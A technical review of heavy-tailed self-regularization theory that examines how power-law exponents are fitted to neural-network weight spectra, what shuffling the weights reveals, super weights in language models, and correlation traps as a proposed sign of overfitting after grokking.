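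If the eigenvalues were independent draws, the standard error of α would be (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. For α = 2.5, that is 0.07 with 500 eigenvalues, 0.21 with 50 and 0.47 with ten. A common rule of thumb is to fit α only when the tail has at least 50. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 copies of a small digit classifier, the standard deviation of α across the copies was 0.25 to 0.4 in the layers with 512 eigenvalues and about 8 in the last layer, which has ten.

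Errors of a few tenths in α matter because HTSR places a boundary at α = 2. As α decreases, a power law's variance becomes infinite at α = 3 and its mean becomes infinite at α = 2. Martin and Hinrichs justify the boundary by noting that the variance is infinite below 2, which is true but also holds between 2 and 3.

The formula above always returns a value greater than 1, but Prakash and Martin report an average α of 0.9 for the first layer of their digit classifier late in training. A fit can produce an α that low only if it also imposes an upper limit on the power law. In 2018, Martin and Mahoney set this limit at the largest eigenvalue.

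### A power law fitted to noise

On a log-log plot, a power law is a straight line with no upper edge, while the MP density falls more and more steeply towards a hard upper edge. Fitting a power law to the MP density therefore gives an average slope that depends on where the fit starts. The table gives the Hill estimate for large matrices of independent, light-tailed entries.

| Shape of the noise matrix | α from the upper half of the eigenvalues | α from the top tenth |
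|---|---|---|
| Square | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| 4 rows per column | 3.5 | 11 |
| 16 rows per column | 5.9 | 19 |

None of these matrices has a heavy tail or any learned structure, yet the first value is close to the HTSR ideal. α grows without limit as the cutoff approaches the bulk edge. The Clauset method has the same problem. Mason-Williams and colleagues applied it to 10,000 random initialisations of a 512 × 512 layer, and a small but noticeable share had an α between 2 and 6, the range associated with good training in HTSR.

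Prakash and Martin warn that α is very sensitive to the cutoff λ_min in trained layers too, and that setting it too high makes the tail too short and α too large. They also found that a correlation trap can distort the fit. The pattern matrix shows how much a single outlier can change α. Its noise alone would give an α of about 3.5 from the top 125 eigenvalues and about 20 from the top ten. Adding the outlier at 11.3 lowers the first estimate only to 3.4 but the second to about 5.5.

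Hu and colleagues point out that the MP law becomes narrower as a matrix becomes less square, so elongated layers look less heavy-tailed than they would if square. The final layer of ResNet-18, a 512 × 100 matrix when the network is trained on 100 image classes, can therefore look undertrained. To correct for this, they cut each matrix into overlapping windows of one fixed shape, pool the windows' eigenvalues and fit α to the pooled spectrum.

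They tested the remedy by using α to decide how many weights to remove from each part of LLaMA-7B, a language model. With 80 per cent of the weights removed, computing α from windows of 2,000 × 2,000 lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 96.0 to 79.4. Windows of 500 × 500 gave perplexities between 88 and 99, which were mostly no improvement. These results suggest that the corrected α ranks layers better, but they don't show that its value is right, because square windows cut from noise would still give an α of 2.1 from the upper half of the eigenvalues.

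Windowing also changes which causes of outliers are visible, favouring extreme entries over learned patterns. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an entry must exceed 64σ to produce an outlier, but in a 2,000 × 2,000 window it must exceed only about 45σ. A spread-out pattern loses about half its strength in such a window, because most of it lies outside, while the outlier threshold falls by only 30 per cent. Comparing a layer with its own shuffles needs no correction for this, since they all have the same shape.

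### From the entry tail to the spectral tail

For outliers caused by independent heavy-tailed entries, α does have a meaning. A very large entry w produces an eigenvalue near w²/N, so an entry tail index of ν gives, as before,

α = 1 + ν/2.

Auffinger and colleagues proved that, for ν < 4, the largest eigenvalues, after rescaling, behave in the limit like independently scattered points whose density has exactly this exponent. Their theorem assumes a fixed ratio of rows to columns. *Eigenvalues and eigenvectors of heavy-tailed sample covariance matrices with general growth rates* (2016) studies the same eigenvalues when one dimension grows as a power of the other.

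The relation can also be used to test whether extreme entries explain a spectral tail with exponent α. If they do, their tail index must be ν = 2(α − 1), which predicts the size of the largest entry. The table gives these predictions for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with Student-t entries. On average, one entry in the matrix is larger than the size in the third column.

| α | ν | Predicted largest entry | Expected entries above the outlier threshold |
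|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 2.5 | about 400σ | about 100 |
| 2.5 | 3 | about 190σ | 27 |
| 2.75 | 3.5 | about 110σ | 6 or 7 |
| 3 | 4 | about 71σ | 1.5 |

An entry of 190σ would be obvious in any histogram drawn over the full range of weights, because the axis would have to extend to 190σ while nearly all the weights lay within a few σ of zero. The exact prediction depends on the distribution, but Pareto entries with ν = 3 would give about 148σ, which would be just as obvious. AlexNet's second fully connected layer is 4,096 × 4,096 and has a fitted α of 2.25, so this explanation would require an entry of several hundred σ.

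The number of eigenvalues in the tail is a further check. With Student-t entries (ν = 3), extreme values would produce only about 27 of the 4,096 eigenvalues. If a layer has α = 2.5 and several hundred eigenvalues clearly above the bulk edge of its shuffles, most of those eigenvalues probably have another cause.

### Exponents above 3

Independent entries can produce a limiting exponent α of at most 3. A larger α would need ν above 4, where the entries have a finite fourth moment. In the large-matrix limit, the largest eigenvalue then stays at the bulk edge, so there is no tail of outliers to fit.

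In matrices of ordinary size, the noise in a large entry's row and column adds to its eigenvalue, and this raises the smaller outliers proportionally more. In a square matrix, an entry with w²/N = 2σ² produces an eigenvalue of 4.5σ², while one with w²/N = 20σ² produces 22.05σ². The tenfold range in w²/N becomes a roughly fivefold range in eigenvalues, which makes the tail look steeper.

For ν = 3, the limiting exponent is 2.5. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, however, a fit starting at 4.5σ² would use about ten eigenvalues and give about 3.7, while a fit starting at 6.25σ² would use only the largest three or four and give about 3.0. Martin and Mahoney found deviations of this kind when they fitted simulated matrices with ν between 2 and 4, and above 4 their fits gave no reliable results. For AlexNet's last layer, they paired α = 3.02 with a ν of about 2.5, whereas the limiting formula would give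 a ν of about 4.

A fitted α of 3.5 therefore does not rule out extreme entries. The entry distribution could have ν below 4, with finite size inflating the fitted exponent, or ν above 4, with a few outliers present by chance. At α = 2.5, finite size strengthens the test. If it has made the tail look steeper than it is, the true ν must be below 3, and the largest entry should be even larger than 190σ.

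A more direct check, which does not use α, is to compare the sorted entries with the sorted outliers, using the outlier formula to calculate how large an entry would produce each eigenvalue. In this matrix, a single entry would have to be about 217σ to produce an eigenvalue of 13.6σ². If the largest entry is 20σ, no single entry produced that eigenvalue.

### The comparison step by step

1. Subtract the mean of the entries, so that an offset does not add an outlier to every spectrum.
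2. Fit the original spectrum by a fixed rule. Record α, the cutoff, the number of eigenvalues above it and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
3. Shuffle the matrix many times and apply the same rule to each copy, including the choice of cutoff.
4. Repeat the fits with the Hill estimator, using the same k for every spectrum.
5. Count the eigenvalues above the shuffled matrix's bulk edge in the original and in each shuffle.
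6. Test whether a power law fits at all, and whether another curve fits better.

The Hill estimate needs only a short function:

```
def hill(ev, k):
    ev = np.sort(ev)[::-1]
    return 1 + k / np.log(ev[:k] / ev[k]).sum()
```

In step 3, the program chooses a new cutoff for each spectrum, so α can change because the tail has changed or because the cutoff has moved. Step 4 separates these effects by fixing k, so that every estimate uses the same number of eigenvalues. The fixed-k estimate is also a valid statistic for the permutation p-value, even when the shuffled spectra follow the MP law and their α does not describe a power-law tail. In that case, the p-value measures how unusual the spread of the original's top k eigenvalues is, and a small α is evidence against exchangeability.

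Equal exponents before and after the shuffle don't show whether the spectrum has a tail. If independent entries with ν = 3 produced a tail, the original and the shuffles would have similar exponents and similar numbers of outliers. A square noise matrix has no tail before or after the shuffle, so α would be about 2.1 both times. The count in step 5 distinguishes the two cases.

A large change in α is easier to interpret than a small one, but its size does not measure how much the layer learned. If α rises from 2.3 to 9 and the shuffled spectra fit the MP law, the tail depended on the arrangement of the entries, but the 9 reflects only the matrix's shape and the chosen cutoff. It is better to report the original matrix's α and the number of eigenvalues that dropped below the MP edge after shuffling. If some outliers remain in every shuffle, the entry values can account for a tail of that length,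 and the arrangement can account for the rest.

For step 6, Clauset and co-authors recommend simulating many samples from the fitted power law and refitting each one by the same rule. The p-value is the share of simulated samples whose distance from their own fit is at least as large as the distance for the real eigenvalues, and a small p-value counts against the power law. A likelihood-ratio test then compares the power law with alternatives fitted to the same eigenvalues. The usual alternatives are the exponential, the stretched exponential, the lognormal (in which the logarithm of the eigenvalue is normally distributed) and the truncated power law (which multiplies λ^(−α) by an exponential decay).

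A truncated power law always fits at least as well as a plain one, as measured by likelihood, because the plain power law is the special case with no exponential decay. Comparing their likelihoods can therefore only show whether the extra parameter improves the fit by more than chance would.

### Do trained spectra follow power laws?

Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with four alternatives in 32 layers of pretrained image classifiers. A truncated power law fitted best in ten layers, all in VGG networks, and a plain power law in the other 22. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022), Thamm, Staats and Rosenow refitted six of those layers and obtained the same exponents to two decimal places. They also ran the simulated test, which checks whether a power law fits well enough in absolute terms.

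| Layer | α, both papers | Best candidate in 2018 | p-value for a power law in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first fully connected | 2.29 | Power law | 0.0004 |
| AlexNet, second | 2.25 | Power law | 0.0004 |
| AlexNet, third | 3.02 | Power law | 0.999 |
| VGG19, first | 2.27 | Power law | 0.0011 |
| VGG19, second | 2.19 | Power law | 0.0007 |
| VGG19, third | 2.07 | Truncated power law | 0.059 |

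The two sets of results are compatible, because a power law can be the best of five candidates and still fit badly. For VGG19's third layer, the 2022 test narrowly failed to reject a power law, but a truncated power law fitted significantly better. Thamm and colleagues tested eight cases in total, including two layers from smaller networks they had trained themselves, and rejected a plain power law in six.

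They also looked at how the local slope changes along the tail. Under a power law, the log-log cumulative distribution has a constant slope, so a Hill plot, which shows the slope averaged over about 20 neighbouring eigenvalues, should have a long flat stretch. They found none in AlexNet's second fully connected layer. VGG19's third fully connected layer had a flat region at an exponent of about 1, but the exponent rose to about 2 for the largest eigenvalues. The cumulative exponent is α − 1, so α rises from about 2 to about 3 within the same tail. The fitted α of 2.07 describes the lower part of that tail.

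How serious these rejections are depends on the length of the tail. If the cutoff is fixed, a gap of about 0.035 between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions is enough to reject a power law at the 5 per cent level with 1,000 eigenvalues. With 50 eigenvalues, the gap must reach about 0.15, so a short tail can pass with a much worse fit. Martin and Mahoney reported a gap of only 0.037 for AlexNet's second layer, so the curve is close to a power law even though the test rejects it.

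In later tests, Mason-Williams and colleagues pooled the eigenvalues of their 100 digit-classifying networks, which gave 51,200 for each of the five larger layers. The lognormal, the stretched exponential and the truncated power law all fit better than the plain power law in every layer. But pooling makes the test very sensitive, and it also mixes networks with different exponents. A mixture of power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law, so the result does not show that each network's spectrum lacked a power law.

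They then individually tested 345 layers from ResNet34, a vision transformer, GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B. The lognormal fitted significantly better than the power law in 20 layers, the power law fitted significantly better in none, and the other 325 comparisons were inconclusive. The power law fitted significantly better than the exponential in 34 layers and significantly worse in nine. Most of these spectra evidently contain too little information to identify the form of the tail, so the data neither establish nor rule out a power law.

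HTSR's proponents have long acknowledged that the fits are delicate. Martin and Mahoney wrote in 2018 that the estimator works reasonably well only for α between about 1.5 and 3.5, although HTSR's bands extend to 6. Martin now describes the tail as a power law within a finite window and calls the theory phenomenological. He bases his case for it on the observation that strong layers often have α near 2. Thamm and colleagues also accept that α can serve as a heuristic for comparing spectra, but deny that it is a genuine property of the tail.

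The exponent α can be a useful measure of how slowly a spectrum decays even if the tail isn't an exact power law. But arguments that depend on the precise value of α require a tail that follows a power law more closely. If the local exponent ranges from 2 to 3 within one tail, it is unclear which side of a sharp boundary at 2 the layer is on, and ν = 2(α − 1) could be anywhere from 2 to 4.

A theoretical reason to expect power laws would support HTSR, and Hodgkinson and colleagues derive such laws at both ends of the spectrum in their random-matrix model. They attribute the tails to correlations in the data, a lower effective temperature during training, and less random singular vectors. Fits to real layers are not yet precise enough to confirm the predicted form.

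## What shuffling shows about trained networks

A global shuffle probably removes most of the heavy spectral tail from an ordinary well-trained layer. Direct evidence is limited because researchers have published few shuffled spectra, mostly as illustrations. Better, though indirect, evidence comes from measurements of real weights, which suggest that most matrices have too few extreme entries to produce a long tail after shuffling, although some matrices in language models contain individual weights that the whole model depends on.

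### Two spectra from VGG16

Martin and Hinrichs illustrate the test with a pair of VGG16 spectra, which provide the most direct comparison. The first has a heavy tail that disappears when the entries are shuffled. Because the layer is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a weight of more than about 69σ, or a mean of more than about 1.7 per cent of σ, would have produced a clear outlier after the shuffle, so the layer can have neither.

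Those limits rule out extreme entries as the source of such a tail. The VGG19 layer of the same shape has a fitted α of 2.19. If independent Student-t entries had produced that exponent, the largest weight would typically be nearly 500σ, and more than a hundred weights would exceed the single-entry threshold of 64σ. Most of those weights would produce outliers in every shuffle.

In the second spectrum, an outlier survives the shuffle. The caption labels both panels as the second fully connected layer of VGG16, but a trained matrix has only one spectrum, so either the panels come from different copies of the layer or one label is wrong. Martin and Hinrichs judge the layer in the second panel poorly trained because a power law fits its spectrum badly, not because of its test accuracy. These two examples show that both outcomes occur, but not how often.

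### The claim that entries are not heavy-tailed

Martin and Hinrichs write that the entries of trained matrices are "almost always well fit to a Laplacian distribution". In November 2026, Martin made the more cautious claim that the entries are generally not heavy-tailed unless the layer is overfit. If that is right and the mean of the entries is close to zero, shuffling them should leave an MP spectrum in any layer that is not overfit.

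Martin and Hinrichs refer to thousands of pretrained models and tens of thousands of layers, and Martin refers to hundreds of models and thousands of layers. But these numbers are for power-law fits to the original spectra. Neither paper gives the number of layers on which its statements about entries are based. This number would be easy to produce, since WeightWatcher can shuffle every layer it analyses.

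The exception for overfit layers also makes the claim harder to test. If heavy-tailed entries are a reason to call a layer overfit, no layer could contradict the claim. A fair test needs a separate measure of overfitting, such as accuracy on new data.

### Evidence from unshuffled spectra

Staats and colleagues compared weight matrices from BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B with the MP law. They calculated σ from each matrix's variance, so their MP curve is also the spectrum a shuffle would give if the entries had light tails and mean zero. Query matrices had large outliers beyond the curve in all three models, while attention-output matrices stayed close to it. In block 20 of Pythia, the value matrix developed strong outliers between training steps 50,000 and 143,000.

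If a matrix's spectrum lies entirely within the MP range, this limits how large its entries can be, even without a shuffle. By the single-entry theorem, no weight in such a matrix can exceed σ(√N + √M). The attention-output matrix in block 10 of Pythia had such a spectrum. It is 1,024 × 1,024, so its limit is 64σ, twice the single-entry threshold.

The query matrices are harder to interpret because their outliers could have either cause. But their singular vectors overlap strongly with the main directions of the layer's inputs, which suggests that the outliers are learned, so shuffling would probably remove most of them.

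*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* also found an MP-like bulk in trained layers. The fit fixed the lower edge at the smallest observed eigenvalue and left the upper edge and the variance free. The fitted curve describes the part of the original matrix that still looks random. The shuffled spectrum has a wider bulk, so the curve does not predict it.

### Student-t fits to real weights

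Quantization stores weights using fewer bits and works best when the available values match the distribution of the weights, so researchers in that field have measured the distribution directly. Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024) profiled 30 networks in *Learning from Students* and concluded that Student's t distribution describes the weights of most of them better than a normal distribution does. Of the 16 networks in their main table, 13 were closer to a t distribution. The average ν across a network's layers ranged from 1.66 for Mistral-7B to 13.47 for FLAN-T5.

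Taken at face value, each fit predicts how many entries of a shuffled matrix would be large enough to produce an outlier.

| Model | Average fitted ν | Example matrix | Single-entry threshold | Expected entries above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13.13 | 768 × 768 | 28σ | practically none |
| LLaMA2-7B | 6.78 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 64σ | 0.0006 |
| Zephyr-3B | 4.59 | 2,560 × 2,560 | 51σ | 0.3 |
| ResNet50 | 2.95 | 512 × 512 (one kernel position) | 23σ | 10 |

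The quantization research and the HTSR papers both imply that the shuffled spectrum of a typical LLaMA2-7B matrix should follow the MP law. The largest of the matrix's 16.8 million entries would usually be about 22σ with ν = 6.78, or about 12σ with a Laplace distribution, and both values are far below the threshold.

An independent count is consistent with this. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* reported 883,337 query weights beyond four standard deviations in LLaMA-3-8B. They make up 0.16 per cent of the model's query weights, compared with about 0.21 per cent for a Student-t distribution with ν = 7, 0.12 per cent for one with ν = 10, and 0.35 per cent for a Laplace distribution.

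ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, would be an exception to the claim that good layers have light-tailed entries if its weights follow a t distribution with ν near 3. In that case, every shuffled 512 × 512 slice should have several outliers.

Dotzel and colleagues' t-distribution fits carry little information about the largest entries, because they were judged by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which a few extreme entries barely change. For LLaMA2-7B, this distance was 0.025 smaller for the t distribution than for the normal. Adding 27 extreme entries to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would be enough to produce a visible tail of outliers, but would change the cumulative distribution by less than 0.000002. The fitted ν therefore describes the bulk of the weights, and it may be quite different from the tail index that governs outliers.

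The fit for Mistral-7B, with an average ν of 1.66, probably fails in this way. At that value the variance is infinite, and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would contain about 190 weights more than 1,000 times the median size. Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, compressed four language models, including Mistral-7B, and describe only a few columns per model that contain a weight on this scale. (The table in Dotzel and colleagues also gives identical values for Falcon-7B and BLOOM-560M in every column, which looks like a copying error.)

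A t-shaped histogram can also arise without any heavy-tailed process. Drawing normal numbers whose variance varies in a particular way produces a Student's t distribution. A layer with normal weights but unequal row scales could therefore have the same histogram as a layer of independent t-distributed weights, and the two would look alike after a global shuffle.

### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified the most extreme weights in language models by their effect on the output. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, they found that removing a single "super weight" could raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing.

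Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models. In OLMo-7B, setting the super weights to zero raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. In the smaller OLMo-1B, weights at the same nine positions produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples tested, so the effect does not depend on an unusual input.

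Super weights occur mainly in the down-projection, the matrix that maps a feedforward layer's results back to the residual stream. Subramanian and colleagues found 80 per cent of the ten largest weights there, and 52 per cent of the hundred largest. In LLaMA-2-7B the down-projection is 11,008 × 4,096, so the single-entry threshold is about 82σ, and an entry must reach about 87σ to produce a clear outlier.

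Published work gives the size of super weights relative to other quantities, which leaves open whether they are large enough to produce an outlier after shuffling. Ren and colleagues looked for columns whose largest weight was at least 1,000 times the column's median, and this rule alone recovered the published super weights of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. In a column of ordinary normal weights, the median absolute value is 0.67σ, so the super weight would be at least 670σ and would produce a very large outlier in every shuffle. But if the column's other weights are less than about an eighth of the usual size, a weight 1,000 times the median could still be below the threshold for an outlier. Knowing σ for the whole matrix would determine whether the super weight exceeds that threshold.

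In Prakash and Martin's digit classifier, the most extreme first-layer weight is about 90 times the layer's initial σ, compared with a threshold of 20σ. This comparison is approximate, and no similar one seems to exist for a large language model.

### Importance and size in the spectrum

A weight can be essential to a model's output without producing an outlier in the spectrum. Suppose the down-projection contains a weight of 40σ, which is half the threshold and so has no visible effect on the spectrum, and the hidden neuron feeding it has an activation 1,000 times the typical activation h. The weight then adds 40,000σh to one output. The other 11,007 inputs to that output have varying signs and typically add up to about √11,007 × σh ≈ 105σh, so the one weight determines the output almost alone.

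The spectrum does not show this because the eigenvalues of X depend only on the weights, while the output depends on the weights multiplied by the activations. Both factors are large for super weights. According to Ren and colleagues, the columns containing super weights multiply the largest activation in the network. When they compressed Llama-2-7B to four bits per weight with an existing method, errors in one such column accounted for 0.020 of the 0.067 increase in loss.

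Large weights can also be unimportant. Subramanian and colleagues found that removing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect in five other models. A very large weight attached to a neuron that is almost always silent would produce an outlier in every shuffle but have little effect on the model. So the number of outliers after a shuffle is a poor guide to which weights a model needs.

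### Large weights that share a row or column

Many large weights in language models cluster in particular columns or neurons. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* found that extreme values in LLaMA2-7B's down-projections were concentrated in specific columns. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) identified "super neurons" in an early feedforward layer, hidden neurons whose incoming weight vectors have unusually large norms. One of them, neuron 7890, responds strongly to the first token of a text. Its outgoing weights are heavy-tailed and send its signal into a few dimensions of the residual stream, including dimension 2533.

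A super neuron can therefore affect two matrices in different ways. In the matrix that feeds it, many moderately large weights share one row or column. If 100 weights of 10σ lie in one column of an 11,008 × 4,096 matrix, they act as a spike of strength 100σ and produce an outlier. A global shuffle scatters them, and the outlier vanishes because each weight is far below the threshold of 82σ. In the matrix that carries the neuron's signal onward, a few weights hold most of the strength, and any that exceed the threshold would still produce outliers after a shuffle.

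*ICQuant* (2025) seems at first to contradict this picture. It took the largest 6.25 per cent of the weights in each row, divided the row into groups of 256 positions, and tested whether these weights were spread evenly among the groups. They mostly were in Llama and Qwen models, except in the attention-output matrices.

But the test is a poor detector of heavy columns. Each group should contain 16 large weights on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.9 by chance. A single heavy column adds at most one to its group's count, which is too small a change for any test on one row to detect. The test also takes the same share of weights from every row, so it cannot detect a heavy row. The cutoff of 6.25 per cent corresponds to only about 1.9σ for normal weights, so nearly all the weights it counts are too small to produce a spectral outlier on their own. The exception for the attention-output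 matrices may arise because different positions in a row belong to different attention heads, whose weights can have different scales.

### Heavy spectra from ordinary entries

Training can produce large eigenvalues without making any individual weight unusual. In experiments by Kothapalli and colleagues, the heavy tail began as a spike. One step of Adam, a common optimizer, shows how a spike can form.

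Adam scales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so the first step moves nearly every weight by the same amount, the learning rate η, in the direction that lowers the loss. If the gradient matrix has rank one, its entries are products uᵢvⱼ, and the sign of each entry is the sign of uᵢ times the sign of vⱼ. The matrix of signs then has rank one as well, and the step adds a spike of strength η√(NM). The spike produces an outlier when

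η > σ(NM)^(−1/4).

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is 1.6 per cent of σ. No weight moves by more than this, and the histogram barely changes. With η = 0.2σ, the step would turn the 1,000 × 250 noise matrix into the pattern matrix of the earlier examples. If the positive and negative shifts roughly balance, a shuffle removes the outlier completely. Later steps can add more patterns of different strengths, and a shuffle would also remove a tail made of many such patterns.

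The random-matrix model of Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney also allows a heavy-tailed spectrum with light-tailed entries, but it describes the eigenvalues, which do not by themselves determine what a shuffle does. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix could have random singular vectors and eigenvalues that all follow a power law with α = 2.5. Each entry is then a sum of thousands of small contributions, so the entries are close to normal. The average eigenvalue is about three times the smallest, which puts the bulk edge after a shuffle at about twelve times the smallest. The shuffled matrix has no eigenvalues above that edge, whereas the original has about 100, the largest of which is typically more than twenty times the edge.

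A diagonal matrix with the same eigenvalues has singular vectors with one nonzero coordinate each, and its largest entries are extreme. Shuffling leaves its largest eigenvalues almost unchanged, because each large entry produces one on its own. A theory of heavy-tailed spectra therefore predicts an MP law after shuffling only if it also implies that the singular vectors spread over many coordinates. In the model of Hodgkinson and colleagues, the singular vectors become less random as the tail grows heavier. If that means they concentrate strongly on a few coordinates, part of the tail could survive shuffling.

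### Heavy-tailed entries from stochastic training

Other theories predict that training makes the weights themselves heavy-tailed. Each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch of examples. In linear regression, the step multiplies the weights by a random matrix and adds a random vector. Most multiplications shrink the weights, but a chance series of others can amplify them many times over. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2021) proved in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* that this process can give the weights a power-law tail, and that for Gaussian data larger steps and smaller batches make the tail heavier. Hodgkinson and Mahoney reached a similar conclusion for a broader class of optimizers.

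The mechanism is easiest to follow for a single weight. Suppose each step halves the weight with probability 8/9 and doubles it with probability 1/9, then adds a small random amount. The chance that later steps ever amplify one of these small amounts by a factor of 2ᵏ is (1/8)ᵏ. With x = 2ᵏ, this chance is x^(−3), so the weight has tail index ν = 3. If the probability of doubling rises to 1/5, the same calculation gives ν = 2.

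If every weight in a layer fluctuated independently in this way, a shuffle would preserve the heavy spectral tail. With ν below 4, large matrices would almost always have outliers before and after shuffling. But the theorems concern the probability distribution of the weights over many possible runs, while a shuffle rearranges the weights of one network at one moment. An unlucky series of batches might amplify a whole layer together. Then σ would grow along with the largest weights, the histogram would keep its shape, and the shuffled spectrum would still follow the MP law. The result of a shuffle therefore depends on how independently the weights fluctuate, which a tail index for the whole weight vector does not determine.

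If SGD makes only a few weights abnormally large, as *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* suggests, the shuffled matrix would have an MP bulk and a few outliers. A down-projection with super weights above the threshold should give the same result.

The two families of theory can predict the same original spectrum but different shuffled ones. In Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment, the spectral tail was heavier at small batch sizes. Stronger correlations among the weights could explain this, but so could heavier-tailed weights, because smaller batches make multiplicative noise stronger. Shuffling the layer trained at each batch size would separate the two explanations. If the outliers disappeared at every batch size, extreme weights could not be the cause. If more outliers remained after shuffling at smaller batch sizes, extreme weights would account for at least part of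 the tail.

### Where comparisons are missing

No published survey appears to count the outliers in each layer before and after shuffling for a range of ordinary pretrained models. The VGG16 pair comes from a single type of layer in a 2014 image classifier. Most large language models have a different architecture, and extreme weights are most likely in their down-projections.

A survey would be most informative where the existing evidence leads to different predictions. Query matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama should lose most of their outliers after shuffling if these come from learned correlations. In the early down-projections of LLaMA-2-7B, at least one outlier should remain after every shuffle if the super weight exceeds 82σ. ResNet50 would test the Student-t fits, which imply about ten weights large enough to produce outliers in a 512 × 512 slice, against the general claim that good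 layers have light-tailed entries. Publishing each matrix's largest weight in units of σ and its ratio m/σ, along with the two counts, would let readers tell an extreme entry from a shifted mean.

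## Correlation traps as a sign of overfitting

Martin and his co-authors argue that correlation traps, the outliers that remain after a global shuffle, can reveal overfitting, in which a network fits its training data well but does poorly on new data. If they are right, anyone with the weights could look for overfitting without any data. Most of the evidence comes from four small training experiments, in which traps appeared at about the time test accuracy fell.

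### How the idea developed

The test began as a WeightWatcher option. Martin and Hinrichs, whose SETOL paper of July 2025 contains the first detailed definition of correlation traps, credit earlier work on HTSR with describing them first. But in May 2026, Prakash and Martin wrote that SETOL had proposed them first.

Each successive paper relied more on correlation traps as evidence of overfitting. In June 2025, Prakash and Martin used the spectral exponent α as their main sign of overfitting and traps as supporting evidence. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, from February 2026, used traps as the primary signal and α as the secondary one. The May 2026 paper used only traps.

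One likely reason is that α behaved inconsistently. When test accuracy fell late in training, the average α of a digit classifier dropped from 2.9 to 1.1, but that of a small transformer rose from 2.02 to 3.89. The transformer's α had been 4.10 before it learned to generalize, so α was nearly the same before the network generalized as after it stopped doing so. The trap count was clearly different, rising from zero in the first case to several per layer in the second.

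By November 2026, Martin was treating traps and a low α as separate problems. A smooth heavy tail can have an α below 2 without any traps. The 2025 paper had presented a fall in α below 2 as an early sign of the collapse, but Martin now writes that traps appear first and that α responds late because the traps distort the fit.

### A misleading name

The test for correlation traps looks for outliers that remain after a shuffle has destroyed the correlations in a weight matrix. Martin and Hinrichs chose the name because they suspected that whatever causes such an outlier may also "trap" the correlations in the original matrix and stop them from forming a clean power-law tail. The test does not examine this hypothesis about the original matrix.

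The expected number of traps depends only on the shape of the matrix and the values of its weights, regardless of their positions. Permanently shuffling every layer of a network that generalizes well would make the network useless but leave its expected trap count unchanged. A trap count can therefore be related to overfitting only indirectly, if training that causes overfitting also tends to change the weight values in a particular way, which is an empirical question.

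### A learning rate that was too high

Martin and Hinrichs produced a trap by training a three-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with increasingly large learning rates. At 16 times the normal rate, the first layer had a heavy-tailed spectrum, and the shuffled spectrum ended at the MP edge. At 32 times, the original spectrum was still heavy-tailed, but one eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix lay outside the bulk. At this rate, α fell below 2 and accuracy declined.

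However, accuracy declined on the training data as well as the test data. An overfit network should do well on its training data, so this looks more like unstable training than overfitting. Very large steps could have produced both the extreme weights and the poor accuracy without either causing the other. Martin and Hinrichs write that a trap may cause the low α or be caused by it. They ran the sweep from five random starting points but show only one spectrum for each learning rate and do not report how many of the five runs had a trap.

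Their description of the shuffle is also ambiguous, because they define a trap by shuffling W but write that they shuffled WᵀW in this experiment. Shuffling W scatters a column of moderately large weights and removes the outlier it causes. In WᵀW, the same column produces one large diagonal entry, which would still cause an outlier after a shuffle. This may only be a slip in the text, but if they did shuffle WᵀW, the outlier at 32 times the normal rate need not come from extreme weights.

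### Training long after grokking

Power and colleagues introduced the term grokking in 2022 for when a network fits its training data almost perfectly but does badly on test data until, much later, its test accuracy suddenly rises. Prakash and Martin continued training for much longer and found that test accuracy fell again while training accuracy stayed at or near 100 per cent. They called this third phase anti-grokking. Varma and colleagues had earlier described "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalize when training continues on a smaller dataset, whereas in anti-grokking the dataset stays the same.

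In the main experiment, Prakash and Martin trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on only 1,000 images, 100 of each digit. They multiplied the usual starting weights by 8 and ran the AdamW optimizer for 10 million steps, without weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights). Each step used 200 images, so every image came up about two million times. Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and then fell to around 50 per cent.

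In the second experiment, a one-layer transformer was trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Its average test accuracy was 40 per cent before grokking, 97 per cent during it and 68 per cent afterwards. Both networks retained much of what they had learned, so *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* exaggerates when it describes them as falling "back to chance". Guessing would give 10 per cent on the digits and less than 1 per cent on the additions.

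| Layer | Traps before grokking | Traps at peak test accuracy | Traps late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| Digits, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 ± 0 |
| Digits with weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Digits with weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Modular addition, average of eight matrices | 0 | 0 | 4.88 ± 1.55 |

These counts come from the 2026 papers. A table in the June 2025 paper lists one trap in each layer of the digit classifier at peak accuracy. This conflicts with the paper's text, which reports no traps before the collapse, and with another of its tables, which lists zero for the first layer. The 2026 papers report zero without explaining the change. If the count of one per layer was right, the network had traps when it was most accurate.

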